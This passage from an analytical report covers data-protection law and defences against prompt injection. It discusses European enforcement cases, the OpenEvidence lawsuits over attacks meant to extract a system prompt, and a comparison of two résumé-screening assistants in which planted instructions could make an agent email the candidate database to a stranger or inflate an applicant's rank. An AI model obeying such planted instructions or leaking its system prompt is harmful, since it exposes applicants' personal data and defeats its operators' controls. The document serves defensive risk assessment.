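European regulators have dealt with related matters but have not decided when this duty is met. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Spain's data-protection authority received its first notification of a breach carried out by an AI agent, which changed personal data and accessed invoices. A notification does not establish that anyone broke the law. In Denmark, Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) announced closer scrutiny of organisations that unintentionally process personal data through public AI tools, which is a different problem from an attack.

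Italy fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in 2024, but a Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. The forum describes the case as the only final GDPR action in Europe during the period when generative AI reached the public. The case did not concern prompt injection.

The most relevant lawsuits are against alleged attackers. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued three competitors in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence accused one, Pathway Medical, of dozens of injection attacks meant to reveal how the system worked. According to JD Supra, Pathway replied that prompting a product through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering.

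None of the three cases had produced a ruling on that question by November 2025. OpenEvidence had dropped its suit against Pathway after another defendant, Doximity, bought Pathway, and had settled with Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). The remaining case, against Doximity, could still matter to defenders because American trade-secret law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The law firm Troutman (2025) asks whether a system prompt can still qualify as a trade secret if the model outputs it freely. To answer that, a court would probably have to examine OpenEvidence's defences.

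Ordinary security cases are a better guide to what a data-protection authority would punish. *Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings* (Rijo, 2026) reports that intruders reached records on 2.2 million people and moved undetected for three days. *Italy fines Wind Tre €1.7m over breaches that exposed 365,000 customers* (Rijo, 2026) describes how fake technical-support calls and 2 million automated requests led to a leak of payment data. If the recruitment assistant sent out thousands of files over several days, a regulator would probably ask why nobody noticed, whether or not a planted instruction caused it.

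### Two versions of the recruitment assistant

Suppose two employers each receive 600 résumés a year that contain planted instructions. The first employer relies on an input classifier, and its assistant can search every candidate's file and send email. The second also uses a classifier, but an isolated model reads each résumé, ordinary software ranks the candidates by fixed fields, and searches cover only candidates for the open vacancy. Recruiters send all emails, and software blocks any to unapproved addresses.

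| Test | Classifier only | Layered measures |
|---|---|---|
| Worst likely result of a missed instruction | A stranger receives the candidate database | An applicant's own entry is false, which may improve their rank |
| State of the art | Ignores standard advice to limit access | Follows it |
| Cost | Low, but nobody recorded why the email tool was necessary | Higher, with some extra work for recruiters |
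| Five functions | Mainly detection, with a block when the classifier raises an alert | Measures for all five, including a tested recovery plan |
| Evidence | The vendor's detection rate | The company's own adaptive tests, logs and a signed risk decision |
| Judgement | Not appropriate | Probably appropriate, if the tests meet the pass marks |

Even if the first employer's classifier catches 95% of the instructions, 30 a year still reach a model that can email the database to a stranger. If one in ten of those works, three attacks succeed each year. Better paperwork would not help, because the employer could cheaply remove most of the danger and has not.

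The same classifier might be enough for an assistant that had no tools and only summarised résumés that a recruiter also read in full. An instruction the classifier missed could make a summary misleading but could not cause a leak.

The second employer could still fail to meet the duty if nobody kept the test results, because it could not prove that its defences were appropriate, even if they were. If tests showed that planted instructions improved an applicant's rank in 1% of attempts, about six times the pass mark of 0.17%, the employer should stop using the assistant to rank candidates until the assistant passes a retest. The employer could still use it to draft emails.

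An employer should reject some versions of the assistant without testing them. With the detectors available now, it could hardly justify one that reads strangers' email, searches every file and sends replies to any address without a recruiter's involvement.
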